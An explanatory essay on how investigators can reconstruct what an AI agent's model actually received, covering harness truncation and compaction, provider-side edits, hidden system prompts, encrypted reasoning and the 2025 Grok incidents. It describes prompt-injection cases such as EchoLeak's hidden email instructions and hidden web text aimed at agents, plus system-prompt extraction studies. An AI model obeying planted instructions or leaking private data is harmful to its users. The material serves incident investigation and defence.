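# Reconstructing what an AI agent actually saw in its context window

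## How a model's input is put together, and why the log differs from it

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by repeatedly calling a large language model and executing the actions requested in the model's output, such as opening a web page or sending a payment. The model only turns one sequence of tokens into another. A token is the unit in which a model reads text, on average a little shorter than an English word. The context window is the maximum amount of text and images, counted in tokens, that a model can take as input in one call. The provider is the company that runs the model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The harness is the software around the model that assembles its input, runs its tools and feeds the results back. The operator is the company or person who builds a product on the model and writes its standing instructions.

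After an agent deletes the wrong files or pays the wrong person, investigators need to establish what the context window contained when the model produced the harmful action. Many agents keep a log, but it often doesn't settle the question. The harness builds a new input for every call, the provider may alter that input on arrival, and the log may match neither version.

### Calls without memory

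A language model keeps no record of earlier calls, so to continue a conversation, the caller must send the complete message history with each request, as Slack's *Managing context in long-run agentic applications* explains. Programmers call such an interface "stateless". The user sees one long conversation, but the provider processes a series of separate requests, each usually with a longer input than the last.

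The history in a request is therefore whatever the harness puts there. A developer can write the model's earlier replies by hand, according to *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's guide to the interface through which harnesses call its Claude models. An investigator who finds a reply attributed to the model in a recorded request can conclude that the text was part of the input on that call, but not that the model produced it.

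### Three calls by a coding agent

OpenAI publishes the code of Codex, its coding agent, so outsiders can follow the input piece by piece. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues use Codex as their reference case in *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) and report that most popular agents, including Claude Code and Gemini CLI, run the same core loop. Their worked example starts with a user asking Codex to fix a TypeError, a common programming error, in a file called main.py.

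That one sentence is a small part of what Codex sends. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the rest. The request includes a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the conversation, which for Codex run to several hundred lines. It also includes tool definitions, which give each tool's name, a description in ordinary English and the arguments it takes. Users can connect tools from outside suppliers, and the descriptions of those tools also become part of the model's input. A supplier's server can change its list of tools during a session. An early version of Codex listed such tools in an inconsistent order, so two inputs could differ in tool order alone.

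A list of messages follows, and Codex adds several before the user's own. One message describes which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask for permission. Two optional ones hold instructions from the user's configuration file and further instructions that Codex gathers from several sources. Another gives the working directory and the type of command shell. The request to fix main.py comes last.

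On the first call, the model outputs a statement that it will read the file, followed by a structured request to run the command that prints main.py. The model cannot run anything itself, so the harness runs the command and receives the file's contents. This returned text is the tool result.

For the second call, the harness resends everything in the first request and appends the model's answer, the tool call and the file's contents. Bolin points out that the old input is an exact prefix of the new one. The Codex team works to keep it that way so that the provider can reuse earlier computation. The model's output now identifies the fault on line 42 and includes a tool call to patch it, which the harness carries out.

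The third request contains all of this plus the patch and a confirmation that it was applied. The harness has now changed main.py on disk, so the copy in the context is out of date, and anyone who opens the file after the session will see different text from what the model received when it located the fault. The model's third output asks to run the test suite, which prints so much that the conversation passes the limit at which Codex shortens it. Codex therefore has to shorten the conversation before the fourth call. Tirmazi and colleagues note that the agent may lose the decision about the fix, the details of the failed tests or the user's original request, depending on what the shortening keeps.

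Codex shortens the input by compaction, which replaces earlier conversation with a summary. From the fourth call on, each input no longer always contains the whole of the previous one, and a reader can't work out the input by adding up everything that has happened so far.

### Four versions of the same text

Suppose an agent pays invoices and looks up a supplier's bank details on the supplier's website. The account number exists in four versions before the model produces a payment. The web page is the source. The text that the fetching tool returns is the tool result. The harness puts that text in a message list and sends it to the provider with tool definitions and settings. The exact contents of that call are the request as sent. The received context is what the model processes after the provider makes any additions, deletions or other changes.

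Between the source and the tool result, the website may serve the agent a different page from the one a person gets, and the tool may strip, convert or cut the page before returning it. Between the tool result and the request as sent, the harness may shorten the text, replace it with a summary or placeholder, or drop it, even if it sent the full text in an earlier request. Between the request as sent and the received context, the provider may add instructions, insert stored earlier messages, fetch an image from an address, or clear old tool results. The supplier can also edit the page later, which doesn't change the tool result or either later version but misleads anyone who checks them against the live page.

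The provider's changes are the easiest to overlook, because the operator's computers never receive the changed input. Even in a plain request to OpenAI, the harness does not control the final input. Bolin explains that OpenAI's server turns the request into the prompt, sets the order of the opening items and supplies the content of a system message.

The log differs more from the model's input when the provider stores the conversation. In an example from OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a program asks for a joke, then sends a second request containing only an identifier for the previous response and the line "explain why this is funny." OpenAI's server retrieves the joke and adds it to the input. OpenAI still bills for the earlier input tokens, so the token count can show that the model processed more than the harness sent. Anthropic has a similar feature in beta, message threads, in which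 later requests carry only the new messages and the stored thread disappears within an hour of its last use. Codex does not use OpenAI's identifier, mainly, according to Bolin, because each request should stand alone and some customers require OpenAI to retain none of their data. A full set of recorded Codex requests therefore contains the conversation as the harness sent it.

Images cause the same problem on a smaller scale. A harness can send Claude an image as data inside the request, or send only a web address or a reference to an uploaded file. If the request contains only a web address, the log doesn't include the image itself, and the owner of the address may later replace it.

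The provider can also remove text. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a feature that operators can switch on to have Anthropic's server replace the oldest tool results in a long conversation with short placeholders before the prompt reaches Claude. The harness still keeps and sends the full history, so in the invoice example, the request could contain the supplier's page intact while the model received only a note that a result had been removed. The server's response reports how many tool results and tokens it cleared. An investigator who has the requests but not the responses would wrongly conclude that the model still had the page.

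### Action logs and conversation logs

The easiest record to obtain is usually a log of actions. A bank's ledger might show that the agent sent a sum to an account at 14:23. The entry would be the same whether the user ordered the payment, a forged invoice supplied the account number, a web page contained a planted instruction to pay, or a summary left out the user's request to wait for approval. These cases need different fixes, and different people are responsible for them.

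EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported to the company, shows the difficulty in a real product. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make the underlying model reveal private information. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) write in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that the public advisories describe what happened but omit the details needed to pinpoint how and why the agent complied. They argue that investigators would need, among other things, the email as Copilot took it in and the intermediate prompts.

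A conversation log is a better record. Most harnesses of the kind described here keep one as a file or database containing the user's messages, the model's replies and the tool results. The log can still omit text the model received or include text it didn't.

A session log may contain text that the model no longer had. Tirmazi and colleagues observe that most deployed agents keep the raw history in storage but feed only the compacted version to the model in later steps. They attribute this to cost and time, estimating that summarising an 800,000-token history afresh for a single query with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 would cost about 13 dollars, and that writing the summary alone would take some 26 minutes. The log may therefore show a user's instruction in full on its first page even though the model, when it took a harmful action, had a summary that left the instruction out.

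This can happen without compaction. The programming site indepth.dev tested a coding agent whose harness stored every tool result in full but built a shortened view for each model call. When the view contained only the first 500 characters of each result, the agent failed the task in all three runs and cost about six times as much as it did with unshortened results. When the harness kept the three newest results whole and shortened only the older ones, the agent passed all three times. Three runs on one small bug are too few to show how often such failures occur. But someone reading the log would see the complete source code and an agent that kept failing to fix a bug in it, for a reason that appears only in the shortened view.

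If a tool shortens its output before returning it, the log and the model's input match, but both lack the rest of the source. The agent can read the file again, but indepth.dev notes that a second read may return a newer version.

A session log may also lack text that the model had. In Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a simulated session of its coding agent Claude Code, the system prompt loads first and takes up about 4,200 tokens, with the comment "You never see it." Text that the provider inserts on its own servers will be missing from both the request and the harness's log.

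When an agent hands part of its work to another, it matters whose context a log describes. In Anthropic's example, Claude Code starts a sub-agent to do a piece of research. The sub-agent reads large files in a separate context window and returns only a summary and a few lines of metadata to the main agent. If the summary is wrong, the main agent acts on the error without having seen the files.

Slack's system for investigating security alerts goes further and passes no message history from one agent invocation to the next. One agent directs the work, specialists gather evidence and a critic checks their findings. Each agent starts from shared documents, such as the director's journal of decisions and hypotheses, and the critic receives a summary of the findings along with tools for looking up the evidence behind them. A complete chronological log of an investigation would record events accurately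 but would not match any agent's input. To explain one agent's mistake, someone has to pick out the documents that agent received and the results it looked up.

### What the received context can answer

An investigator may want to know which instruction was in force. A copy of the operator's settings is not enough to determine this, because instructions accumulate during a session. When a user changes Codex's permissions halfway through, the harness keeps the old permissions message in the context and appends a new one in the same format. Anthropic likewise lets operators add a system message mid-conversation with the same authority as the original system prompt. OpenAI's interface ranks messages by role, with system above developer, developer above user, and user above the model's own earlier replies. The investigator therefore needs all the messages in order, with their roles.

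The text alone may be enough to show which document supplied a value, such as the account number in the invoice example. If a long account number occurs in only one place in the context, a tool result, it almost certainly came from there, since a model is very unlikely to produce the same digits by chance. In Codex's requests, each tool call shares an identifier with its result, so an investigator can trace the number back to the command that fetched it. A value that occurs in several places, or a common one like a round sum or a default file name, is much harder to attribute.

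It is harder still to tell whether a model took account of a warning. If the warning was missing from the context the model received, the model could not have used it in that call, even if the session log contains it. But finding the warning in the context does not show that the model used it. Tirmazi and colleagues cite a finding by Liu and colleagues that language models use long contexts unevenly and are less accurate when the relevant information is in the middle. Ezell and colleagues include such lapses among the causes of incidents, and describe a coding assistant that overlooks an existing piece of a codebase and plans a duplicate.

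If investigators can get the model's written reasoning, it may help them tell whether the model missed a warning or processed it and overrode it. However, Ezell and colleagues caution that such reasoning does not always reflect the process that produced the action. They could not determine from the public information on EchoLeak whether Copilot failed to tell the hidden commands in the email from its user's requests, or identified the commands as malicious and complied anyway.

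## Instructions and reasoning the investigator cannot read

Providers and operators do not have to show users the text they add to the context. An outside investigator has to get that text from someone who can read it, and only the provider can read some of it.

### Layers of hidden text

Text that the provider adds, such as the system message that OpenAI's server supplies for Codex, usually comes first in the context. Providers add more text in their own chat products. Ezell and colleagues note that a developer's own interface includes a system prompt by default, while a program that calls the model directly may get none. The same Claude model can therefore run under Anthropic's instructions in Anthropic's app and under a hotel chain's instructions in a booking assistant.

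Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, collected operators' system prompts from commercial services, some about 4,000 tokens long. The prompts combined a role for the model with formatting rules, tool instructions, decision logic and safety rules. Many products hide both the prompt and the steps between a request and its result, so someone using an agent that operates a phone or a browser may see only its final actions.

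The operator can normally read tool definitions in the request. OpenAI's interface also lets a developer add a tool partway through a conversation. If OpenAI's server later shortens that conversation automatically, it saves the tool's definition inside an encrypted item. The model can still call the tool, but the operator can no longer read its definition in the request.

Either company can also insert text after the conversation has started. An operator's harness may append a reminder of a rule or, as Codex does, a new statement of permissions. If the operator changes certain settings during a conversation and OpenAI's server then shortens the conversation, the server inserts an item that restates the current reasoning effort and output format. The response includes this item, so an operator who keeps responses can read it.

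The model's earlier reasoning is the hardest layer to obtain. Many models reason at length before they answer, and some providers withhold that reasoning. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, noted that xAI's Grok 4 gave users no way to see its reasoning. An agent may still need the reasoning on later calls, so a provider can return it in encrypted form for the harness to store and send back. OpenAI documents an encrypted item that carries "key prior state and reasoning" into the next call and is "not intended to be human-interpretable." The operator then has an exact copy of the request but cannot read part of it. If the operator has also required OpenAI to retain nothing, that unreadable copy may be the only one left.

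The table shows who can normally read each layer when an operator builds an agent on another company's model.

| Text in the context | User | Operator | Provider | Outside investigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text the provider adds | Only if published | Only if published or returned in the response | Yes | From the provider |
| Operator's system prompt | Rarely, unless the harness is open source | Yes | Yes | From the operator |
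| Tool definitions | Rarely | Yes, until they go into an encrypted item | Yes | From the operator's recorded requests |
| Reminders from the harness | Rarely | Yes | Yes | From the operator's recorded requests |
| Items the provider inserts mid-conversation | Rarely | Only if returned in the response | Yes | From recorded responses or the provider |
| Earlier reasoning in encrypted form | No | Has the data but cannot read it | Yes, while processing the call | From the provider, if it can and will decrypt it |

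When one company is both provider and operator, its staff can read every layer of instructions, and everyone else depends on them for that information. This was the case in 2025, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, twice posted offensive material on the social network X.

### Grok in May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok's account on X began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. A user who asked why business software is hard to replace might get a passage about attacks on farmers. To outside observers, plausible causes included a change in training, posts Grok had retrieved from X, and an edit to its system prompt.

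xAI gave its explanation a day later, and VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reprinted it. At about 3:15 that morning, someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt, which "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic." The change had circumvented xAI's code review. The company promised stricter checks and a monitoring team working around the clock, and began to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, this essentially confirmed the leading theory, that someone had altered the prompt, as in an earlier incident in February.

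The statement gave the time of the change and its general subject, but did not name the person responsible or quote the added text. Without the exact wording, an investigator cannot tell whether the instruction was to give a certain answer when asked about South Africa, which fits xAI's description better, or to raise the subject everywhere, which looks more like what Grok did. The missing text also left open whether the 14 May change was responsible for Grok casting doubt on the Holocaust death toll that month. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified this.

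Grok also told a user that "some rogue employee at xAI" had altered its prompts. This explanation adds no evidence, since Grok had no memory of the change and could search X, where xAI had posted its statement.

### Grok in July 2025

By July, outsiders could read xAI's published prompts, and they used them to explain the next incident. They probably picked the wrong lines.

Over the 4 July weekend, xAI added an instruction that Grok should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). On the morning of 8 July, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, described complaints about another new instruction, to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. That day Grok's account posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed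 the "politically incorrect" instruction the same day, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Willison's best guess, published two days later, was that these two instructions were the cause.

xAI's own account, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, blamed different text. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to a piece of code had brought a set of obsolete instructions back into use for the X account. They stayed active for 16 hours. To find the lines responsible, xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system and compare the results. It named three lines. One told Grok to "tell it like it is" and not to fear offending the politically correct. Another told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and to reflect them in the reply.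 The third told it to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. According to xAI, these lines made Grok echo the posts already in a thread, including hateful ones.

Willison then looked for the "politically correct" line in the history of xAI's published prompts and found it had never been there. Staff updated the repository by hand, and it did not show what the account was running. Two months earlier, xAI had presented publishing its prompts as a remedy for undisclosed changes.

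xAI's account is better evidence than the outsiders' guess, since only xAI had both sets of instructions and could run the experiments. But nobody outside the company could repeat them, and the statement names the lines without giving any results. The timing doesn't settle the matter either, because the new published instructions and the obsolete ones were in force together for much of 8 July. The statement is also loose about wording. It puts "follow the tone and context" in quotation marks as if it were the instruction, although the line it lists reads differently.

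The full prompt would not have explained everything either. Willison quotes Ian Bicking's objection that changing other models' system prompts does not push them into Nazism, which suggests that xAI's training also played a part. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that developers first train such models on unfiltered online data. According to xAI, the earlier posts in each thread also mattered, so explaining a single reply would require the thread Grok received as well as its instructions.

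Afterwards xAI removed the obsolete code and published the new system prompt. Within days it reported that Grok 4 had produced the word "MechaHitler" again, for a different reason. When users asked for its surname, Grok 4 had none, so it searched the internet and picked up the meme. xAI added an instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity, and later appended the words "even when asked". In this case anyone could read the exact text of each change in the repository.

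### Disclosure by the owner

Disclosure by the owner is the best way to recover a hidden instruction, because the owner can supply the exact words and test their effect. But the owner also chooses what to release. In July, xAI quoted three lines from a larger set of obsolete instructions, and readers could not tell whether the other lines softened or reinforced them. An investigator should therefore ask for the whole text as the model received it, with the suspect lines marked.

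Owners also disclose text by accident. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that in August 2025 Grok's website exposed the prompts for its personas, including a therapist, a romantic companion and a conspiracy theorist. Because Grok had a separate system prompt for each persona, an investigator has to know which persona the user had chosen.

### Published prompts

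Anthropic publishes system prompts for Claude in its release notes. Ezell and colleagues cite an entry from September 2024, when Anthropic told Claude 3.5 Sonnet not to call news from after its cutoff date unverified or a rumour, but just to tell the user that date. They suggest that users may have found the earlier responses confusing. An investigator can use a dated entry like this to estimate whether the instruction was in force during a given conversation.

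A published system prompt is evidence about the developer's own interface, but it is weak evidence about an operator's product built on the same model. Even in the developer's interface, the model may have received a different text from the published one. xAI writes its prompt files in Jinja, a template language that lets software fill in gaps and include or omit passages for each conversation. In the Grok 3 prompt of May 2025, which Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025) reproduces in Chinese, a line about searching the web appears only if search is on, and a passage about remembering past conversations appears only if memory is on, so these two settings alone allow four different prompts.

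Researchers who need a realistic prompt also have to approximate it. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of attacks that plant false memories in agents, rebuilt the prompts of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mainly from leaked copies, and checked Claude's against Anthropic's release notes. Its main source for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the leaked prompt of a sibling model, Claude Opus 4.6. It left the date, model name and knowledge cutoff blank, to be filled in at run time. This is good enough for testing an attack, but an investigator would have to show that the product was using that text on the day in question.

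Open-source harnesses come closest to meeting that standard, because their prompts are in the source code. If investigators know which version of Codex was installed and have the user's configuration, they can read Codex's instructions directly. They still can't see anything the provider added after the request arrived.

### Prompts repeated by the model

A model's system prompt is in its context, so the model can reproduce some of it when a user asks. Several groups have compared such output with the real prompt and found that it is often close in meaning but much less often exact.

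*Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023) compared the output of several models with prompts that the researchers already knew. Across seven open models, the share of prompts recovered exactly ranged from 42.5 to 74.1 percent, and the share recovered at least approximately ranged from 67.9 to 94.5 percent. For one version of Vicuna the figures were 42.5 and 94.2 percent, so more than half of the approximate matches differed in some way from the real prompt.

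Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, had a coding agent question 41 commercial models and reported recovering the system prompt from every one. They counted a recovery as successful if repeated attempts produced similar text. By their own grading, only 2 percent of the recovered prompts were verbatim and 29 percent were detailed paraphrases. The remaining 68 percent contained little beyond the model's basic identity and generic guidelines.

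Repeated attempts can also produce the same false answer. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI, and six of those never named the right one. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to output from other companies' models in the training data. They reached the models through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, and a model called this way may have no system prompt. Some of the recovered "prompts" may therefore describe how a developer trained the model.

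The results were better where the researchers could check them. Their text for Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.89 against the prompt xAI had published, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. The score for Codex, whose real prompt is in its public source code, was 0.67. In controlled tests, agreement between attempts correlated closely with accuracy, but Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that without a known prompt their score measures only agreement.

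A version of a prompt can score high on similarity to the original even when it reverses an instruction. In an example from Li and colleagues, the real prompt tells an agent to access the user's calendar and summarise upcoming meetings. A version that tells the agent to refuse to do this scored 84 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, a common measure of shared wording, while a version that keeps the instruction but rephrases it scored 27. The higher-scoring version would mislead an investigator trying to learn whether the agent had permission to open the calendar.

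Recovered text can also contain rules that were not in the original prompt. When Li and colleagues tested their method on a prompt for a warehouse stock bot, the result matched every keyword they had marked as important, including those for the rule to act when stock falls below ten units. It also added duties to consider supplier reliability and regulatory compliance. Their score counts recovered keywords and does not penalize additions. Across 150 prompts, the method recovered 31 percent of the keywords on average, and a simpler method did worse as the prompts became longer and more complex.

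An agent with web access may also return a prompt it found online instead of its own. Willison suggested that when Grok 4 Heavy did produce a prompt, it might have found the published one for ordinary Grok 4 through a search. When a user reported that the model had refused to reveal its prompt, he first took this for a deliberate restriction, then noted that the website might be failing to display the text. He concluded that outsiders could not tell what had happened. Someone questioning a model after an incident is likely to get the current prompt, which the operator may have corrected by then. Such output is useful as a lead, because investigators can use an unusual phrase to work out what to ask the owner for, but it can't establish the wording at the time of the incident.

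### Reasons for secrecy

Operators treat system prompts as trade secrets. Li and colleagues describe them as a critical part of a service's intellectual property and warn that a competitor with a copy could reproduce the service at almost no cost. Another argument for secrecy is security. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a model that provides detailed answers once a user has established an "educational context". An attacker who reads that rule knows to claim an educational purpose.

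Li and colleagues tried to measure this second risk. In their test on a chatbot, a planted instruction succeeded 13 percent of the time without the recovered prompt and 77 percent with it, but the attack text was worded differently in the two conditions, which may explain some of the gain. Secrecy is also weak protection. Zheng and colleagues found that telling a model not to reveal its prompt lowered the recovered text's similarity to the original by only 6 percent, and a much more elaborate defence lowered it by 18 percent. Igor Babuschkin of xAI wrote, in a post he later deleted, that the company left its prompts unprotected on purpose so that users could see what it asked of Grok.

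Neither reason for secrecy justifies withholding the text from an investigator who agrees to keep it confidential. Ezell and colleagues distinguish what an incident report should contain from what developers and deployers should keep and hand over on request. If the text stays confidential, however, readers of the report cannot check conclusions that rest on it, and other operators using similar wording do not learn that it is dangerous. Publishing the lines that caused the harm, after an investigator has compared them with the full prompt, would solve much of this problem and reveal little of commercial value. Investigators need to request encrypted reasoning separately from the provider, because the operator cannot read it.

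### What the operator should version and date

An operator should keep every version of its prompt text, with the times each entered and left service. This record should come from the system that deploys prompts, because a log of approved changes would have missed Grok's May edit, which bypassed review. Withdrawn versions should stay in the archive because a code update can bring them back into use, as one did at xAI in July. The operator should therefore also keep dated versions of the code that selects and joins the pieces of the prompt, along with the tool definitions and any personas.

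An investigator needs the values that filled a prompt template as well as the template itself. In December 2024 Willison reported that Grok's system prompt began with the user's name, X handle and location, so an attacker could plant an instruction that took effect only for one named person. An investigator who ran the same question with the right template but another user's details could miss the fault. The operator should store these values for each call, along with the date, model name and any other text inserted at run time.

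Feature flags, the switches that turn parts of a product on or off, need the same treatment. Ten independent flags that each add or remove a passage allow 1,024 versions of one prompt. Operators often turn a feature on for a small share of users first, so settings can differ between users on the same day, and a list of current settings won't show which passages a particular user's agent received.

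All of these records need times in a single standard, preferably Coordinated Universal Time. xAI's May statement gave the time of the change as 3:15 a.m. "PST" (Pacific Standard Time), but California is on daylight time in May, so 3:15 PST is 4:15 a.m. there. If xAI meant 3:15 local time, an investigator who took "PST" literally could match an hour of that morning's replies to the wrong prompt.

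## How web pages, files and tool outputs are changed before the model reads them

An operator can archive every version of the instructions it writes, but web pages, files and command output come from elsewhere, and the harness usually changes them before the model receives them. It does this mainly to reduce cost, because it resends each result on later calls. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) found that agents running benchmark tasks later used only 27 percent of the tokens in their tool outputs. It counted a line as used if the agent later mentioned a value in it, such as a file path or a number. A warning with no such value would count as unused even if the agent obeyed it, so a harness could not safely discard all of the other 73 percent.

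### From the server's response to the tool result

Suppose the invoice agent fetches a supplier's web page to find its bank details. The supplier's server returns HTML, the code from which a browser draws a page, or redirects the tool to another address. WebFetch, the fetching tool in Claude Code, follows redirects on the same host automatically, according to *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025). If the redirect leads to a different host, the model receives the new address and has to call the tool again. WebFetch also reuses each response for 15 minutes by default, so the text can be slightly older than the tool call's timestamp. With Codex, the gap may be much longer. Its web search by default uses an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages, according to the June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*.

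Many pages load part of their content with scripts after the HTML arrives. A browser runs those scripts, but a tool that only downloads the HTML does not. If a script loads the supplier's account number, a person using a browser sees the number, but a model that relies on a download-only tool does not. Other agents use a browser, so an investigator has to find out which kind of tool fetched the page.

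The tool then converts the HTML to plain text or to Markdown, which marks headings and links with ordinary characters. The converter in Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, strips scripts, styles and what its documentation calls "noise". Conversion can change the meaning of a page. Suppose the supplier's page shows an old account number crossed out next to the new one. If the converter keeps the digits but drops the crossing-out, the model receives two account numbers with nothing to show which is current.

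Converting a page to plain text can also remove its tables. Anthropic's *Tools reference* has a table showing how much command output Claude receives. One plain-text conversion of that page from October 2026 omits the table but keeps the sentence that introduces it, up to the colon, and then continues with the next paragraph. Someone reading that copy learns that the limits differ for successful and failed commands, but not what the limits are.

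Navigation text and styling code can also crowd out a page's content. *Key Findings for Claude's Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted* describes independent tests in which Claude fetched pages and reported what it received. With the fetching tool in Anthropic's developer interface, Claude estimated that navigation made up the first 60 to 65 percent of a short page's text, with the documentation intact after it. In Claude Code, the page's styling code filled the entire length limit. The percentages are rough because they are Claude's own estimates.

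WebFetch then applies a length limit. In October 2026 it read up to 100,000 characters of a page per call, according to Anthropic. From version 2.1.290 of Claude Code, the result for a longer page includes the amount of text the model has not received.

For most fetches, WebFetch then passes the converted text to a second model with a prompt describing what to extract, and the main model receives only the answer. In October 2025 the second model was Claude Haiku 3.5, a small, fast model, running with an empty system prompt. Anthropic describes the tool as "lossy by design" and warns that the second model may report that something isn't on a page only because the prompt didn't ask about it.

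Suppose a supplier's page gives an account number and, further down, asks customers to phone before paying into it. The agent asks WebFetch for the bank details, and the smaller model that reads the page returns only the number. Someone who later reads the page may conclude that the agent ignored the notice, although the main model never received it. An investigator therefore also has to reconstruct the smaller model's context, with its own input, prompt and output. Crush, an open-source coding agent, raises a similar problem, because the description of its fetching tool on git.secluded.site reserves the tool for sub-agents.

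Sometimes a tool result contains an error message or a false report instead of text from the source. Before version 2.1.212 of Claude Code, an error message from an overloaded server could reach Claude as if it were the page's content. Before version 2.1.208, a file search with an invalid pattern returned "No files found" even when the text was there. An investigator who knows the harness's version can check for faults like these.

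### Limits in three harnesses and a fetching tool

Harnesses set different limits on the length of tool results and handle the excess differently. OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* recommends keeping 10,000 tokens of a long tool result, half from the start and half from the end, with a note between them stating how much is missing. *TurnCost* (2026), a study of what coding agents cost to run, gives the default for SWE-agent, an open-source harness.

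| Harness | Type of result | Default limit | What the model gets beyond it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Output of a successful command | About 30,000 characters | A short preview from the start, and the path of a saved file | Anthropic, September 2026 |
| Claude Code | Output of a failed command | About 10,000 characters | An excerpt from the start and end, with no path | Anthropic, September 2026 |
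| Claude Code | File read | A token limit | The first page, with a notice that the view is partial | Anthropic, October 2026 |
| Claude Code | Web page | 100,000 characters per call | Usually a smaller model's answer, whatever the length | Anthropic, October 2026 |
| Codex | Command output, including files printed by a command | 10,000 tokens (recommended) | The start and end, with a note of the amount removed | OpenAI, undated, covers GPT-5.3-Codex |
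| SWE-agent | Any tool result | 100,000 characters | The shortened text with a marker | *TurnCost*, October 2026 |
| Crush | Web page | 50 KB | The path of a temporary file | git.secluded.site, undated |

Limits on tool output change between versions. timkellogg.me's *Bluesky Thread* (2025) quotes a post by Mario Zechner, who wrote that since August 2025 Codex had cut any command output to 256 lines or 10 KB and sent only the first and last 128 lines. Users can also change the limits. A sample configuration file from OpenAI sets the limit at 12,000 tokens stored per tool output. Today's documentation may therefore give the wrong figure for a past incident.

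Size limits can also cut instructions. Codex reads only a set number of bytes from AGENTS.md, a file of users' standing instructions for the agent, so a rule near the end of a long file may never reach the model. 0xkato.xyz's *What Codex Actually Sends to the Model* reports a test that used a local server to record each request from Codex. When one tool's description contained 5,000 distinct markers, the next request included only 1,046 of them. When Codex started in a project's top folder, its requests left out the AGENTS.md file in a subfolder, even after Codex had listed that subfolder's contents, because the listing added only file names to the context.

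Some harnesses shorten nearly all tool output. The terminal agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) replaces command output longer than 100 characters with a line count, so the model may receive only a statement that the command ran and printed 312 lines. It moves even larger outputs to a file and leaves a 500-character preview.

### A warning on line 1,412

Suppose an agent has to move customer records to a new database and delete the old one. The migration script writes a log of 3,000 lines of 80 bytes each, or 240,000 bytes. Line 1,412 is a warning that 312 records did not copy. The last line is "Migration complete". The agent prints the log, finds no problem and deletes the old database.

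For example, a tool might return 3,000 lines of 80 bytes each, with a warning on line 1,412. OpenAI's guide suggests estimating tokens by dividing the number of bytes by four, so a limit of 10,000 tokens allows 40,000 bytes. The first and last 250 lines each take up half of that. The model receives lines 1 to 250, a note that about 50,000 tokens are missing, and lines 2,751 to 3,000, so it never receives the warning. A limit of 12,000 tokens would keep 300 lines at each end and still omit the warning.

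The requests that 0xkato.xyz recorded fit this rule. A 20,000-line log added about 41,000 bytes to the next request, and a 10,000-line command output added about 45,000. By the author's local count, the second came to roughly 16,000 tokens, so anyone who looked for the missing lines by counting real tokens up to 10,000 would put the cut in the wrong place.

Claude Code would have given the model a different input from the same log. If the command that printed the log succeeded, the model would have received a short preview from the start of the log and the path of a saved copy, and would have seen "Migration complete" only if it opened that copy. If the command failed, the model would have received about 10,000 characters, or 125 lines, from the start and end of the portion that Claude Code reads back, which is 30,000 characters by default. An exit code of 1 usually means an error, and Claude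 Code treats it as a failure for most commands but as a normal result for a few, such as text searches. An investigator therefore needs the command's exit code as well as its output to establish what the model received.

A model can ask for lines that were cut from a tool result, so a cut does not prove that the model never saw them. The evidence on how often agents do this is mixed. In *Agents Don't Paginate*, Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026) examined logs from software that connects coding agents to services such as issue trackers. They found no case in which an agent requested the second part of a shortened result, but this did not hold in two other sets of logs that outside teams supplied. *TurnCost* found shortened results in 367 of 600 runs by coding agents. The agent's next action was a narrower search 77 percent of the time when the harness added advice on how to recover the missing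 text, compared with 44 percent when the result had only a marker. The two studies measured different things, since an agent can search again without asking for the next part. The *TurnCost* data also don't show whether the agents recovered the right text, and they leave out runs that reached their step limit.

For a single incident, the investigator should look at the calls between the cut and the harmful action. If the migration agent searched the log for "warning" before it deleted the database, the model probably received line 1,412. If the agent deleted the database in its next call, the model had not received that line. The deletion would still be a poor decision, because the note in the middle of the result said that most of the log was missing.

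An edit to a file doesn't prove that the model saw the whole file. Anthropic requires Claude Opus 4.6 and older models to read an existing file before changing it, but a command that prints only the first few lines satisfies the rule. Newer models can edit some files without reading them.

### Text that a person would miss

The model sometimes receives text that a person viewing the same page can't see. Styling can hide part of a page, such as a menu that opens on a click, but a converter that works from the HTML may keep the hidden text. An attacker can hide instructions for an agent the same way. JFrog's *New Invisible Attack Creates Parallel Poisoned Web Only for AI Agents* points out that such text is still in the page the server sent, so a scan can find it. If a site instead sends agents a different page, the copy sent to a person doesn't contain the planted text.

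A copy of the HTML can show that hidden text existed, but not that the model received it, because one converter may remove hidden elements and another may keep them. To find out, the investigator needs the converted text, or must run the same version of the converter on the same HTML.

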